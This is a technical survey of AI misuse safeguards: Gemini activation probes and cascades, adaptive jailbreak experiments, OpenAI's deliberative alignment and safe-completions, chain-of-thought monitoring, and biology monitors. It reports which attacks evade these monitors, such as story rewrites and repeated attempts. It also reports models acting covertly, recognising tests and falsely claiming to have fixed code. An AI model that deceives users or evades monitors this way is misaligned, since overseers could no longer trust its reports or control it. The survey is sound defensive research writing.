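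Taking a maximum causes the opposite error, because a long prompt has more chances of a stray high score. If each of 900,000 positions had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, the whole prompt would have a 59% chance of at least one. A window of 10 tokens reduces this risk because several neighbouring tokens have to score high together.

| Design | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged |
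|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest value of a moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Maximum of rolling means (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

A version of MultiMax with 20 heads caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of long ordinary prompts, so its detection rate alone would have been misleading.

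Training on long prompts also works, as the last row of the table shows, but the team avoided it because the volume of data makes it 22 times as expensive. If a model had 5,000 activations per token at the chosen layer, each stored in two bytes, a single million-token prompt would fill 10 gigabytes. The full training set doesn't fit in the memory of the chips that train the probe, so engineers have to build software that keeps moving data in and out. Developers would face this expense again for each new model they guard.

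Training a probe takes little compute, so the team also searched for designs automatically. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to raise its score, tried about 2,500 probe designs and found one similar to MultiMax on its own. Its best design missed 4.76% of the long attacks. The team describes this design as trained only on short prompts, which is true of its weights, but AlphaEvolve used some long prompts to score candidates, so the search drew on information that wasn't used for the hand-made designs.

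Automatic search needs a carefully built scoring program. When the team used AlphaEvolve to improve attacks, some early candidates were so long that they crashed the servers, and the scoring program counted the missing replies as successes.

### Tests that differ from the training data

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on 3,175 prompts, chose thresholds on a separate validation set, and measured errors on a third set. They made the three sets contain different kinds of prompts. The ordinary traffic in the training set came from one Google product, and the ordinary traffic in the other two sets came from another. The ordinary validation prompts were unrelated to coding, while the ordinary short prompts in the test set were all coding requests. Long prompts, known jailbreaks and attacks rewritten by a language model appeared only in the test set.

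This design imitates what happens after launch, when users send kinds of input the developer didn't collect. It also makes the results look worse than those of a study that splits one dataset at random. On 12 public classification tasks without such shifts between training and test data, a plain attention probe did about as well as any of the new designs.

To choose a threshold, the team had to decide how bad each type of error is. It gave a weight of 50 to flagging ordinary traffic, 5 to missing attacks and 2 to flagging legitimate security questions. The published totals match this formula:

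weighted error = (50F + 5M + 2S) / 57

F is the average share of ordinary prompts flagged, M the average share of attacks missed, and S the average share of legitimate security prompts flagged. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, F is about 0.5%, M about 11.5% and S about 16.9%. The weighted error is (25 + 57.5 + 33.8) / 57 = 2.04%. This is not a share of prompts, and it can be low even when the rate of missed attacks is high.

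The weights treat a missed attack as much worse than a wrongly flagged request, even though one percentage point of flagged ordinary traffic counts as much as ten points of missed attacks. This is because the weights apply to rates, and harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks. Suppose again that 1 request in 100,000 is an attack. Out of 10 million requests, 1% of the ordinary traffic is about 100,000 requests, while 10% of the attacks is 10. At that base rate, the weights treat one missed attack as being as bad as about 10,000 wrongly flagged requests.

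The team gives security questions a low weight because, it says, flagging them occasionally is acceptable, while ordinary prompts should almost never be flagged. If there were one security question for every 25 ordinary prompts, each wrongly flagged request would count equally. If security questions were more common than that, each wrongly flagged security question would count less than a wrongly flagged ordinary prompt. The choice of weights depends on the customers, and a company that sells Gemini to security teams would probably want different ones.

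### Does the probe beat a language model?

| Type of error | Weight | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary prompts flagged | 50 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Long ordinary prompts flagged | 50 | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Short security questions flagged | 2 | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Multi-turn security conversations flagged | 2 | 19.7% | 11.5% |
| Short attacks missed | 5 | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 5 | 6.1% | 3.0% |
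| Multi-turn attacks missed | 5 | 13.5% | 26.3% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 5 | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 5 | 20.7% | 42.5% |
| Weighted error | | 2.04% | 2.64% |

Flash has the lower total. It flags less ordinary traffic and is much better at detecting attacks that develop over several turns or are hidden inside a story. The probe's weakness on multi-turn attacks may come partly from its training data, which included only 41 such attacks.

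Parts of the paper's text are more favourable to the probes than these figures. According to one passage, a variant of the selected probe outperforms every language model tested, but in the main results it scores 2.50%, worse than both Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%). The claim may be left over from an earlier draft, in which missed attacks had a weight of 1 instead of 5. With those weights, the selected probe scores better than the two models, at 0.88% against 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. But the threshold chosen with those weights lets through 70% of the attacks rewritten as stories, and the team changed the weight because too many attacks were being missed.

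There is good evidence for the more modest claim that the probe performs comparably to Flash and Pro at a much lower cost, which the team puts at less than a ten-thousandth of a language model's. The selected probe also beats Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the smallest model in the comparison, which has a weighted error of 3.71%.

The error bars are wide enough that small differences mean little. The team trained each design 100 times from different random starting weights and kept the version that did best on the validation set. The probe's 95% interval estimates how much the result would vary across repeats of this whole procedure. It understates the total uncertainty because it leaves out the effect of having a limited number of test prompts, which Flash's interval estimates. Some test sets are also small. The 11.48% for multi-turn security conversations, for instance, is what 7 errors in 61 conversations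 would give.

The evidence that the new designs beat the old ones is much stronger. In simulated repeats of the procedure, the selected probe beat both linear probes every time and the ordinary attention probe more than 99% of the time. It beat AlphaEvolve's design 51% of the time, which is roughly chance.

### Sending only the uncertain cases to Flash

The probe and Flash make different mistakes, so the team combined them in its two-threshold cascade. Flash classifies only the prompts that the probe scores between the thresholds. Google's probe can classify a prompt as an attack by itself, unlike the probe in Anthropic's final system. This saves computation, but nothing checks the probe's most confident alarms.

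To find good thresholds, the team starts with a system that sends every prompt to Flash. The team then shifts prompts to the probe step by step, starting with those that have the highest and lowest probe scores. Each time, it chooses the step that adds the least weighted error per Flash call avoided. Some steps reduce the error because the probe correctly classifies some clear cases that Flash gets wrong. Past a certain point, the error rises again because the added cases are ones the probe can't classify reliably.

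According to the paper's main figure, error is lowest when the cascade defers about 8% of cases to Flash, and is then lower than for either classifier alone. The paper also reports that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly 1/50 of its cost. Both figures imply a large saving, but they don't obviously agree. If all prompts cost the same to check, deferring 8% would cost about 1/12 as much as running Flash on everything, and a cost of 1/50 would mean deferring only 2%. An appendix gives the share deferred as about 3%, or 1/33 of the cost. The 1/50 may describe a cheaper setting than the one with the lowest error, or the deferred prompts may be shorter than average.

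The gain in accuracy is less certain because the error bars of most settings overlap. The team also drew its cost curve by trying thresholds on the test data, which tends to favour the cascade, but it argues that this matters little because it varied only one quantity.

*Beyond Linear Probes*, published a few months before the Gemini paper, applies the same idea inside a single probe. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, start with an ordinary linear probe and add terms that capture how activations act in combination:

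s = w₀ + w · z + Σ λ_r (u_r · z)² + Σ μ_r (m_r · z)³ + …

Here z is the average activation over all tokens, and the other symbols are learned weights. The team trains one term at a time and freezes the earlier ones, so the probe gives a usable answer after any number of terms. It stops adding terms once the probability of harm is close enough to 0 or 1. For example, with limits of 10% and 90%, the probe stops if the first score is −3, a probability of about 5%, but computes the next term if the score is +0.5, or about 62%.

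Oldfield and colleagues tested this on four models of up to 30 billion parameters with WildGuardMix, a public collection of harmful and harmless prompts. For some models and types of harm, the extra terms raised accuracy by up to 10% over a linear probe. Stopping early performed about as well as the full version while using only slightly more computation than the linear probe.

Such a dynamic probe saves little money by itself, because probes already use almost no computation compared with a language model. It could save more as the first stage of a cascade, if its extra terms let it decide cases that would otherwise go to Flash. However, it starts by averaging the activations, and that step failed on Gemini's long prompts. A developer would first have to replace the average with something like a rolling window.

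### Predicting the next model's probe

Developers want to know in advance how many labelled examples the next model's probe will need. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 openly available models from five families, using between 32 and a million labels for each. Public datasets were too small or too easy, so they built six new ones. Each contains pairs of examples that differ only in the words that decide the label, such as a request about printing banknotes and the same request about stage money.

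They measure error as E = 1 − AUROC, where AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one. Guessing gives an error of 0.5. With plenty of labels, the error falls to a floor that depends on the size of the guarded model, N, in billions of parameters:

E(N) = A · N^(−α)

For probes that judge the truth of statements in the Qwen2.5 family of models, A is 0.15 and α is 0.22, so doubling the model's size lowers the floor by about 14%. With a limited number of labels, D, the error is higher:

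E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N), with B = 3,400

For a model with 7 billion parameters, the error floor is about 0.098. The formula gives an error of 0.144 with 10,000 labels, 0.103 with 100,000 and 0.098 with a million. Beyond 100,000, more labels therefore help little. Only a larger model or a different kind of probe could lower the error much further.

These formulas predicted the error for the next larger model in a family to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. They can also help a developer choose a design. For a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, they predicted that Anthropic's design, which reads every layer, would do better than a simple probe reading only the last token once there were more than 9,300 labels. The measured threshold was 9,100.

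The constants vary a lot between model families. Doubling a model's size cuts the error by 24% in one family and 7% in another, so a developer has to measure several of its own smaller models first.

AUROC is also a poor guide to users' experience. A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 might catch 95% of attacks with no false alarms, or it might catch none until it flags 5% of harmless prompts. The training and test examples also come from the same datasets, so the laws wouldn't have predicted the averaging probe's failure on long prompts.

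### Deployment and adaptive attackers

Google now runs probes against cyber misuse in the public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed these probes, but they don't say which design or thresholds Google chose or what happens to a flagged request. They also don't report a refusal rate for live traffic, so the best evidence about the deployed system comes from tests of the research probes. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies safeguards before a model reaches the capability thresholds in its safety framework, so the use of probes doesn't imply that Gemini had reached one.

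The team says its methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attackers, who change their prompts in response to the defense. It cites research arguing that doing so may be extremely hard or even impossible. The selected probe missed 2.4% of attacks that used known jailbreaks, but 42.5% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories without feedback from the probe.

Feedback turned out to add little. In one experiment, an attacking model had up to ten turns to get each of 100 harmful requests past the monitor and draw a harmful answer. After each turn it learned whether it had succeeded at either. The team compared this with simply repeating the first turn. If M of N independent first attempts succeed, the chance of at least one success in T attempts is

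1 − (1 − M/N)^T

Repetition did better than learning from feedback whenever the attacker had more than one turn. AlphaEvolve then improved the attacker's instructions, raising the attacker's success rate on a single attempt from 20% to the 26% given earlier. If every request were equally easy, at least one of ten attempts at that rate would succeed 95% of the time. The real figure is lower because failures cluster on the harder requests.

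An attacker who can succeed just by trying repeatedly needs little skill, but leaves a record of flagged prompts. A system that reviews whole accounts can use that record, but a probe that classifies each prompt separately can't. The probes also don't run on the model's output, so they can't stop an answer that becomes harmful partway through. The team names output probes as an important next step.

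## OpenAI's deliberative alignment and safe-completions

OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains the guarded model itself to recall the company's safety specification and reason about it before answering, whereas classifiers and probes check what goes into the model or what comes out of it. *Deliberative alignment* (2024), OpenAI's paper on the method, describes it as the first approach to teach a model the text of its safety rules directly. The company used it for the o-series, its reasoning models of 2024 and 2025.

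Ordinary safety training often does little against determined attackers, as Sharma and colleagues found when they replayed their red-teamers' attacks. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024), in *Deliberative Alignment*, blame two features of such training. The model has to answer at once, however tricky the request, and it has to guess the rules from labelled examples because it never sees them. Even Constitutional AI, an earlier Anthropic training method that starts from written principles, uses them only to produce the training examples. (Despite the name, it is separate from the Constitutional Classifiers.)

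OpenAI's detailed policies are too long to put them all in every prompt. Each runs to 5,000–10,000 tokens, and together they would exceed the model's context window. They would also slow down every harmless request, and the model might still miss the relevant rule.

### One request through the training

Suppose a shopkeeper finds a note in which someone boasts about shoplifting and explains how to do it. The shopkeeper asks the model to translate the note into English. The request is harmless, but the note contains the kind of text that safety training teaches a model to avoid.

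1. **A helpful model.** The developer starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful, without any safety data. It would translate the note, but it would also write a shoplifting guide for anyone who asked.

2. **Answers written with the rules in view.** The prompt carries a label for its safety category, here illicit behaviour. The developer adds the detailed rules for that category, summaries of the others, and an instruction to cite whatever is relevant. OpenAI's rules forbid advice that facilitates wrongdoing but allow the model to summarize or otherwise transform a text that contains such advice. In its chain of thought, the model notes that the text describes theft, finds the exception and decides to translate without adding anything. Then it writes the translation.

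3. **Filtering.** A judge, which is another reasoning model with the same rules in its prompt, reads the request, the chain of thought and the answer, and gives a score. It does this k times, and the lowest score counts:

   score = min(s₁, s₂, …, s_k)

The developer keeps only examples with high scores. If the judge overlooked a flaw in 20% of its readings and the readings were independent, it would overlook the flaw in all three readings 0.8% of the time. In practice the judge is likely to repeat some of its mistakes, so the gain is smaller.

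4. **Removing the rules.** The developer deletes the rules from the prompt, leaving the shopkeeper's original request, the chain of thought and the translation. It then fine-tunes the helpful model on many such examples, mixed with data for other skills. The model has to reproduce reasoning about a rule that is no longer in front of it, so it learns the rule itself.

5. **Reinforcement learning.** The model now answers new requests, and a judge that knows the rules scores the answers. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the model refused to translate the note, the judge would give it a low score, just as it would if the model added shoplifting tips of its own.

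People still write the rules and supply some of the labels that show the judge what an ideal response would be, but they don't have to write any of the answers. Because those labels contain errors, OpenAI presents them as another AI's opinion and asks the judge to agree or disagree.

### How o1 compared with the models of its day

| Test (higher is better) | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
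| Resisting the most effective jailbreaks (StrongREJECT) | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Handling difficult requests for forbidden content | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Answering harmless questions that sound alarming (XSTest) | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Translating or transforming text the user supplied | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Answering other requests the policy allows | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Following the style rules for messages about self-harm | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.92 |

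StrongREJECT combines 60 forbidden requests with 35 jailbreak techniques. The score in the table counts only the 10% of techniques (three or four) that work best on each request. Guan and colleagues also had 35 trained reviewers check results for four of the models, because the automatic grader sometimes misgraded responses to the more elaborate jailbreaks.

o1 resisted these jailbreaks better than two Google models (Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash) and two from Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku and Sonnet). Gemini 1.5 Flash did slightly better on the alarming but harmless questions, with 0.94, but scored only 0.05 on jailbreaks. Newer models have long since replaced all of these. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives o3, a successor to o1, scores of 98.5% or more against known jailbreaks. That test measures the share of safe answers across attacks, instead of counting only the most effective ones,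 so nobody should read the difference from 0.88 as progress.

The request about the shoplifting note belongs to the fourth row, where the improvement over GPT-4o is among the largest. But o1 was a newer model that could reason at length, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from deliberative alignment.

Comparing o1-preview with o1 doesn't settle the question either. OpenAI used the fine-tuning stage for both and added the judge's reward in reinforcement learning only for o1. The later model resists jailbreaks much better but does slightly worse on three of the six tests. It also scores much higher on style, but that is because OpenAI changed the style rules between the two releases, so o1-preview was graded on rules it had never learned.

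### What each training stage contributed

Guan and colleagues therefore ran an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. They trained versions of o1-mini, a smaller model, with safety data in both stages, only one, or neither. The version with safety data in both stages was much better than the version with none at avoiding forbidden content, resisting jailbreaks and following the style rules. The two versions with safety data in one stage scored in between. This is good evidence that both stages help, at least in a small model with a reduced training set-up. Safety training also made the model refuse more harmless requests in this experiment, whereas o1 refused fewer than GPT-4o.

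The team also gave the version without safety training a summary of all the rules in its prompt. It still did worse than the fully trained version, and often worse than the version with safety data only in fine-tuning. It had particular trouble with the style rules.

Another test measured how often the model recalled the right rules. On requests it should refuse, the trained model cited the correct category in its chain of thought 75% of the time, compared with 27% for the untrained model. On requests that need a careful partial answer, such as messages about self-harm, the figures were 91% and 21%.

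A model that reasons from rules instead of memorizing examples should cope with attacks that weren't in its training data. To test this, the team removed all encoded and non-English text from one version's safety data. Against jailbreaks that hide the request in an encoding, this version scored 0.97, compared with 0.95 for a version trained on the full data and 0.65 for one with no safety training. Against jailbreaks translated into other languages, the scores were 0.69, 0.68 and 0.44, in the same order. The safety training clearly carried over to both kinds of attack, although the model still failed to refuse nearly a third of the translated ones.

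This layer needs no separate classifier, but some of its protection depends on longer reasoning. When the team let o1 reason for longer, it resisted more jailbreaks and followed the complicated style rules for medical and legal advice more closely. Its scores on easier tests hardly changed. Customers therefore pay for more tokens and wait longer, mostly on difficult requests.

### Why yes-or-no refusal fails on dual-use requests

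Deliberative alignment taught models the rules, but for many subjects the rules still allowed only two choices, to comply or to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can work badly. When o3 was given two prompts asking for the same technical details about igniting fireworks from a distance, it fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious.

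The wording of a prompt is weak evidence of what the user wants. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* points out that someone who asks about fireworks could be preparing a holiday display, doing a school project or building explosives. A model that can only comply or refuse will misjudge some of these people. It may give a bomb-maker exact figures or refuse to help someone with a display permit. An attacker who learns which wording sounds innocent can get a full answer.

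For GPT-5, OpenAI used an approach it calls safe-completions, which trains models to consider what their answer would make possible instead of mainly what the user seems to intend. Given the innocent-sounding prompt, GPT-5 withheld the figures but named the relevant safety standards, recommended the manufacturer's data sheets and offered to draw up a general circuit model without numbers. The 2024 rules already required something similar for self-harm and for medical or legal advice, and the new training applied the idea much more widely.

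OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour so that the test is whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier, rather than whether the user is seeking advice on wrongdoing. For instance, a model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves operate, but no usable instructions. Intent still matters when it is obvious, so if a user announces a plan to hurt someone, the model should refuse to give even general information.

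### The reward for GPT-5

The fine-tuning stage works much as before, except that the model learns to choose between a direct answer, a safe partial answer, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. The larger change is in reinforcement learning, where two reward models each score the answer from 0 to 1. The total reward is

r = h · s

The safety score s is 1 for an answer that follows the policy and 0 for a severe violation, with values in between for minor violations. The helpfulness score h is high if the answer does what the user asked or serves the user's underlying goal in another way, for example by suggesting a safe alternative.

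Here is how the reward might work for the fireworks question, with invented scores:

| Answer | Safety (s) | Helpfulness (h) | Reward (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact figures | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| "I can't help with that" | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| General guidance and where to find data | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| The same guidance with slightly too much detail | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

Because the reward multiplies the safety score s by the helpfulness score, helpfulness can't make up for serious harm. If s = 0, the reward is zero however useful the answer is, whereas averaging the two scores could still give 0.5. A bare refusal also earns little, so training encourages the model to find something useful it can safely provide.

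The last row shows a possible weakness. A slightly unsafe answer can earn more than a completely safe one because the penalty for a minor violation is small. How often this happens depends on how strictly the safety model scores borderline answers. In the controlled experiment described below, the model trained with this reward did slightly worse than the refusal-trained one on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly mild. This is consistent with the model trading a little safety for helpfulness, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

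### A controlled experiment and a product comparison

Yuan and colleagues tested the new training in a controlled experiment with two models resembling o4-mini, which differed only in whether they received refusal training or safe-completion training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. OpenAI had trained o3 with deliberative alignment too, but had taught it the older approach of either complying or refusing.

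Only the controlled experiment supports a causal claim. GPT-5 Thinking differs from o3 in its architecture, training data and general ability, and any of these could make GPT-5 Thinking safer. But the controlled experiment tests the reward and the new fine-tuning examples together, so it can't separate their effects.

Both comparisons used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four answers to each.

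| Measure | Controlled experiment | GPT-5 Thinking against o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety on dual-use prompts | Better | 9 percentage points better |
| Safety on malicious prompts | About the same | 10 percentage points better |
| Safety on biology prompts | About the same | Much better |
| Answers that human reviewers called safe | 90% against 87% | 90% against 85% |
| Human reviewers found it more helpful / less helpful | 53% / 30% | 56% / 32% |

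On 620 prompts related to biological risks, safe-completion training raised helpfulness by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 4 but left safety unchanged. GPT-5 Thinking was much safer than o3 on the same prompts, so much of the safety improvement may come from something other than safe-completions. OpenAI suggests that stronger models learn the method better. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it.

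The helpfulness scores also need careful interpretation. In the controlled experiment, helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than a point, but a model can gain a point just by adding some safety education to a bare refusal, which raises its score from 1 to 2. The automatic grading also counts helpfulness only for answers graded as safe. o3's detailed answer about fireworks would therefore not count in its favour, although a licensed technician would probably prefer it to GPT-5's.

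The human reviewers provide a useful check because they compared the answers directly and never saw OpenAI's policy. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they clearly preferred the safe-completion model for helpfulness and rated a third fewer of its answers as plainly unsafe. So the controlled experiment gives fairly strong evidence that the new training makes a model more useful without making it less safe overall, and some evidence that its remaining mistakes are less serious.

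GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were also less harmful. On biology prompts, the grader rated the harm of its unsafe answers as moderate or high 14.7% of the time, compared with 42.7% for o3. A refusal rate would not show this difference because it only measures how often a model refuses.

### Training against covert behaviour

A safety specification can also cover what a model does on its own initiative. In 2025 OpenAI worked on scheming with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. A model is scheming when it pretends to follow its developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), the teams measured covert actions, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task.

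OpenAI trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to reason about a short set of rules before acting. The rules forbid covert actions and strategic deception, and no other goal or instruction can justify an exception. A model that is unsure whether an action breaks the rules must assume it does. If it can't complete the task without breaking the rules, it must stop and tell a person.

| Model | Covert actions before training | After training |
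|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

The tests consisted of 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. Different researchers built them independently of the training tasks, so the models can't have done well just by memorizing similar cases. However, some rare but serious failures remained.

The improvement was much smaller on conversations resembling ordinary ChatGPT use, where a typical deception is claiming to have fixed some code without having done so. The training cut the rate of deception in these conversations by a little more than half, from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warns against comparing this result directly with the others because it was measured differently.

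One possible reason for the difference is that the models recognised the artificial tests. The researchers edited the chain of thought to check whether this matters. Covert actions became more common when they removed remarks about being in a test and rarer when they inserted them. Models also recognised tests more often after the training. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

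It is hard to say how large that part is. The rate of covert actions by o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. If the training achieved this only by making o3 recognise more tests, and recognising a test always prevented covert actions, o3 would have had to newly recognise about 97% of the tests in which it would otherwise have acted covertly. That seems high, so the training probably had some other effect too, but test recognition could still account for much of the drop. The training might also have taught the models to hide their behaviour better, which would produce the same test results.

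OpenAI trained GPT-5 differently to reduce everyday deception. It gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, such as using a deliberately broken tool, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't finish. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5 Thinking deceived users in 17% of the coding tasks, compared with 47% for o3, and in 11% of the tasks with broken browsing tools, compared with 61% for o3. The two models also differ in other ways, so this training may not account for the whole reduction.

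### Why the judge doesn't see the chain of thought

The researchers could study covert behaviour in this way only because the models wrote down much of their reasoning. OpenAI tries to preserve this in training. In deliberative alignment, the judge is given the chain of thought when it filters examples for fine-tuning, but only the answer during reinforcement learning. The reward models for safe-completions are not given the chain of thought either.

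Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning pose different risks. In fine-tuning, the model imitates a fixed set of examples, while in reinforcement learning it tries many variations and training reinforces whatever scores well. If the judge graded the reasoning during reinforcement learning, the model could learn to write reasoning that looks good without changing its behaviour. A monitor that reads the chain of thought for signs of misconduct would then miss the cases it is meant to catch.

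A judge that sees only the answer can't correct a model that refuses for the wrong reason or considers something harmful before deciding against it. The developer accepts this limit in training to keep the chain of thought useful to a separate monitor. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* lists such monitoring and safety training as complementary layers.

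The protection is incomplete because fine-tuning also shapes the chain of thought. A model trained on thousands of examples that cite the rules may cite them just because the examples did, so a citation doesn't prove that the rule determined the answer.

The rule is also easy to break by accident. OpenAI discovered that graders had received the chain of thought in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear sign that this had made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed the evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* and mostly agreed. A developer that relies on this separation needs software that checks every training run, because giving a grader the full transcript doesn't produce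 an error message.

### What tests on open models found

Outside researchers have tried similar methods on openly available models because they can't repeat OpenAI's training on OpenAI's own. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) names SafeChain and STAR-1, two training datasets with detailed reasoning about safety. It also describes research in which short, simple reasoning made models about as safe as longer reasoning did, which suggests that some of the deliberation may be unnecessary.

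Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, had larger reasoning models write the examples, then fine-tuned small models without reasoning skills on them. They tested two of the small models against an attack program that rewrites its prompt after each failure, for up to eight turns. Fine-tuning cut the attack's success rate from 88% to 68% against Llama 3.2 1B, and from 68% to 18% against Qwen 2.5 7B.

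Larger teachers gave safer answers but did not always produce safer students. Small teachers damaged the students' general abilities. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters lost about half its score on general tests after learning from a teacher with 1.5 billion.

The small models were also inconsistent. When Pathmanathan and Huang drew eight answers to the same harmful request, many models that had failed at first gave safe answers more than half the time. The unsafe answers tended to resemble the behaviour of the model before its safety training. The researchers measured this by comparing the activations of the two versions at the last token of the answer:

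similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a holds the activations of the trained model and b those of the original. The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. Choosing the least similar of eight answers reduced successful attacks by 28–35% on average across three benchmarks, and a similar reduction remained after reinforcement learning. But the system has to generate eight answers, and scores on general tests fell by about 8–11%. The method made almost no difference against the adaptive attacker.

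These experiments don't replicate OpenAI's method exactly. OpenAI starts with a model that can already reason and has it write its own training examples, whereas these student models learned reasoning and safety at the same time from another model. This difference may account for some of the remaining unsafe behaviour. The results do show that a model can learn to write convincing reasoning about safety and still return to its earlier unsafe behaviour.

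*Beyond SFT* (2025) also reports that fine-tuning open reasoning models on safety examples sometimes made them worse at mathematics and science, depending on the quality of the data. Reinforcement learning improved safety more consistently across types of harm. This fits OpenAI's finding that fine-tuning alone isn't enough.

### What OpenAI's 2026 models use

Safe completion is still a central safety measure for GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), reasoning allows the company's models to follow specific guidelines and policies. This is the basic idea of deliberative alignment, but the statement doesn't establish that OpenAI still follows every step of the 2024 method. The tests now cover an agent's actions, such as those it takes through a connected service, as well as what it writes.

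OpenAI has added training against automated attackers, which are models that search for jailbreaks. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests come from an attacker that supplied no training data, so that OpenAI can check whether the protection extends to new attacks. OpenAI reports separately that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. For the fixed tests in the system card, OpenAI notes that the attackers designed their prompts to defeat earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. If the same is true of the cyber set, the gap may exaggerate the improvement.

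The system card's jailbreak tests leave out the external safeguards, so they measure only the protection that comes from training. A model that refuses more than nine in ten of these requests still needs classifiers and account monitoring, because attackers can try again.

### A layer that comes only with the model

Customers can buy access to a model with this training but not the training alone, because the rules are mixed into the model's weights with everything else it has learned. Another developer can follow the published method, as Pathmanathan and Huang did, but has to train its own model.

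The layer is also slow to repair. To change a trained rule, OpenAI has to generate and filter new examples, retrain the model and check that it hasn't lost other abilities, whereas Anthropic could retrain and test a classifier within a few hours. After OpenAI changed its style rules, o1-preview, an older model that hadn't been trained on them, followed the new rules for self-harm only 1% of the time.

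OpenAI also released the faster version of GPT-5 knowing that it did worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, and promised future improvements. It judged the failures on sexual exploitation to be low severity.

A system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, is quicker to change than the model's training. When GPT-4o became excessively flattering in 2025, OpenAI withdrew the new version and adjusted the system prompt of the version that remained. But OpenAI says system prompts influence a model less than training does, which is consistent with the 2024 experiment that put the rules in the prompt.

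OpenAI trained Astra to apply either its normal limits or stricter ones, so the company can switch to the stricter limits for users it considers high-risk without retraining the model. This works only for settings OpenAI prepared in advance. For a rule nobody foresaw, a developer needs either a new version of the model or a separate safeguard, such as a classifier that reads a written policy each time it runs.

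## OpenAI's combined safeguards for biology and cybersecurity

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It was the first product for which OpenAI activated its full safeguards against biological weapons, including a monitor that checks answers against a written policy. GPT-5 Thinking came out a month later with the same monitor. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 Thinking could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as if it could, much as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4.

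OpenAI expects dangerous users to keep probing its models for weeks or months. Like Anthropic, it therefore worries more about a jailbreak that keeps working than about a single bad answer.

### How the biology layers divide the work

The layers all classify biological content the same way. Weaponization covers help that has almost no legitimate use. High-risk dual-use content gives real help with designing, modifying, growing or deploying a self-replicating agent. Vaccine researchers may also need this help. Low-risk dual-use content is general explanation that wouldn't enable anyone to do laboratory work.

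The first layer is the trained model. OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking to refuse all weaponization requests and, through safe-completions, to keep its answers on dual-use topics too general to act on. This is the only layer that can turn a risky request into a safe and useful answer, but jailbreaks sometimes defeat it.

The monitor checks for dangerous answers that the model gives anyway. Its first tier is a fast classifier that decides only whether a text is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model decides which category the answer belongs to and whether the user may see it. The system scans user messages, tool calls and final answers in all GPT-5 Thinking traffic.

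Anthropic's cascade also runs a fast check before a slow one, but its first stage checks for harm, while OpenAI's checks the topic. A false story about why the user wants the information might mislead a harm classifier, but the text would still be about biology. The drawback of OpenAI's approach is that the slower model also has to process every harmless biology question.

The system blocks an answer only if both tiers flag it, so the two tiers amount to one safety layer. The first tier saves computation, but it can't catch anything the second would miss.

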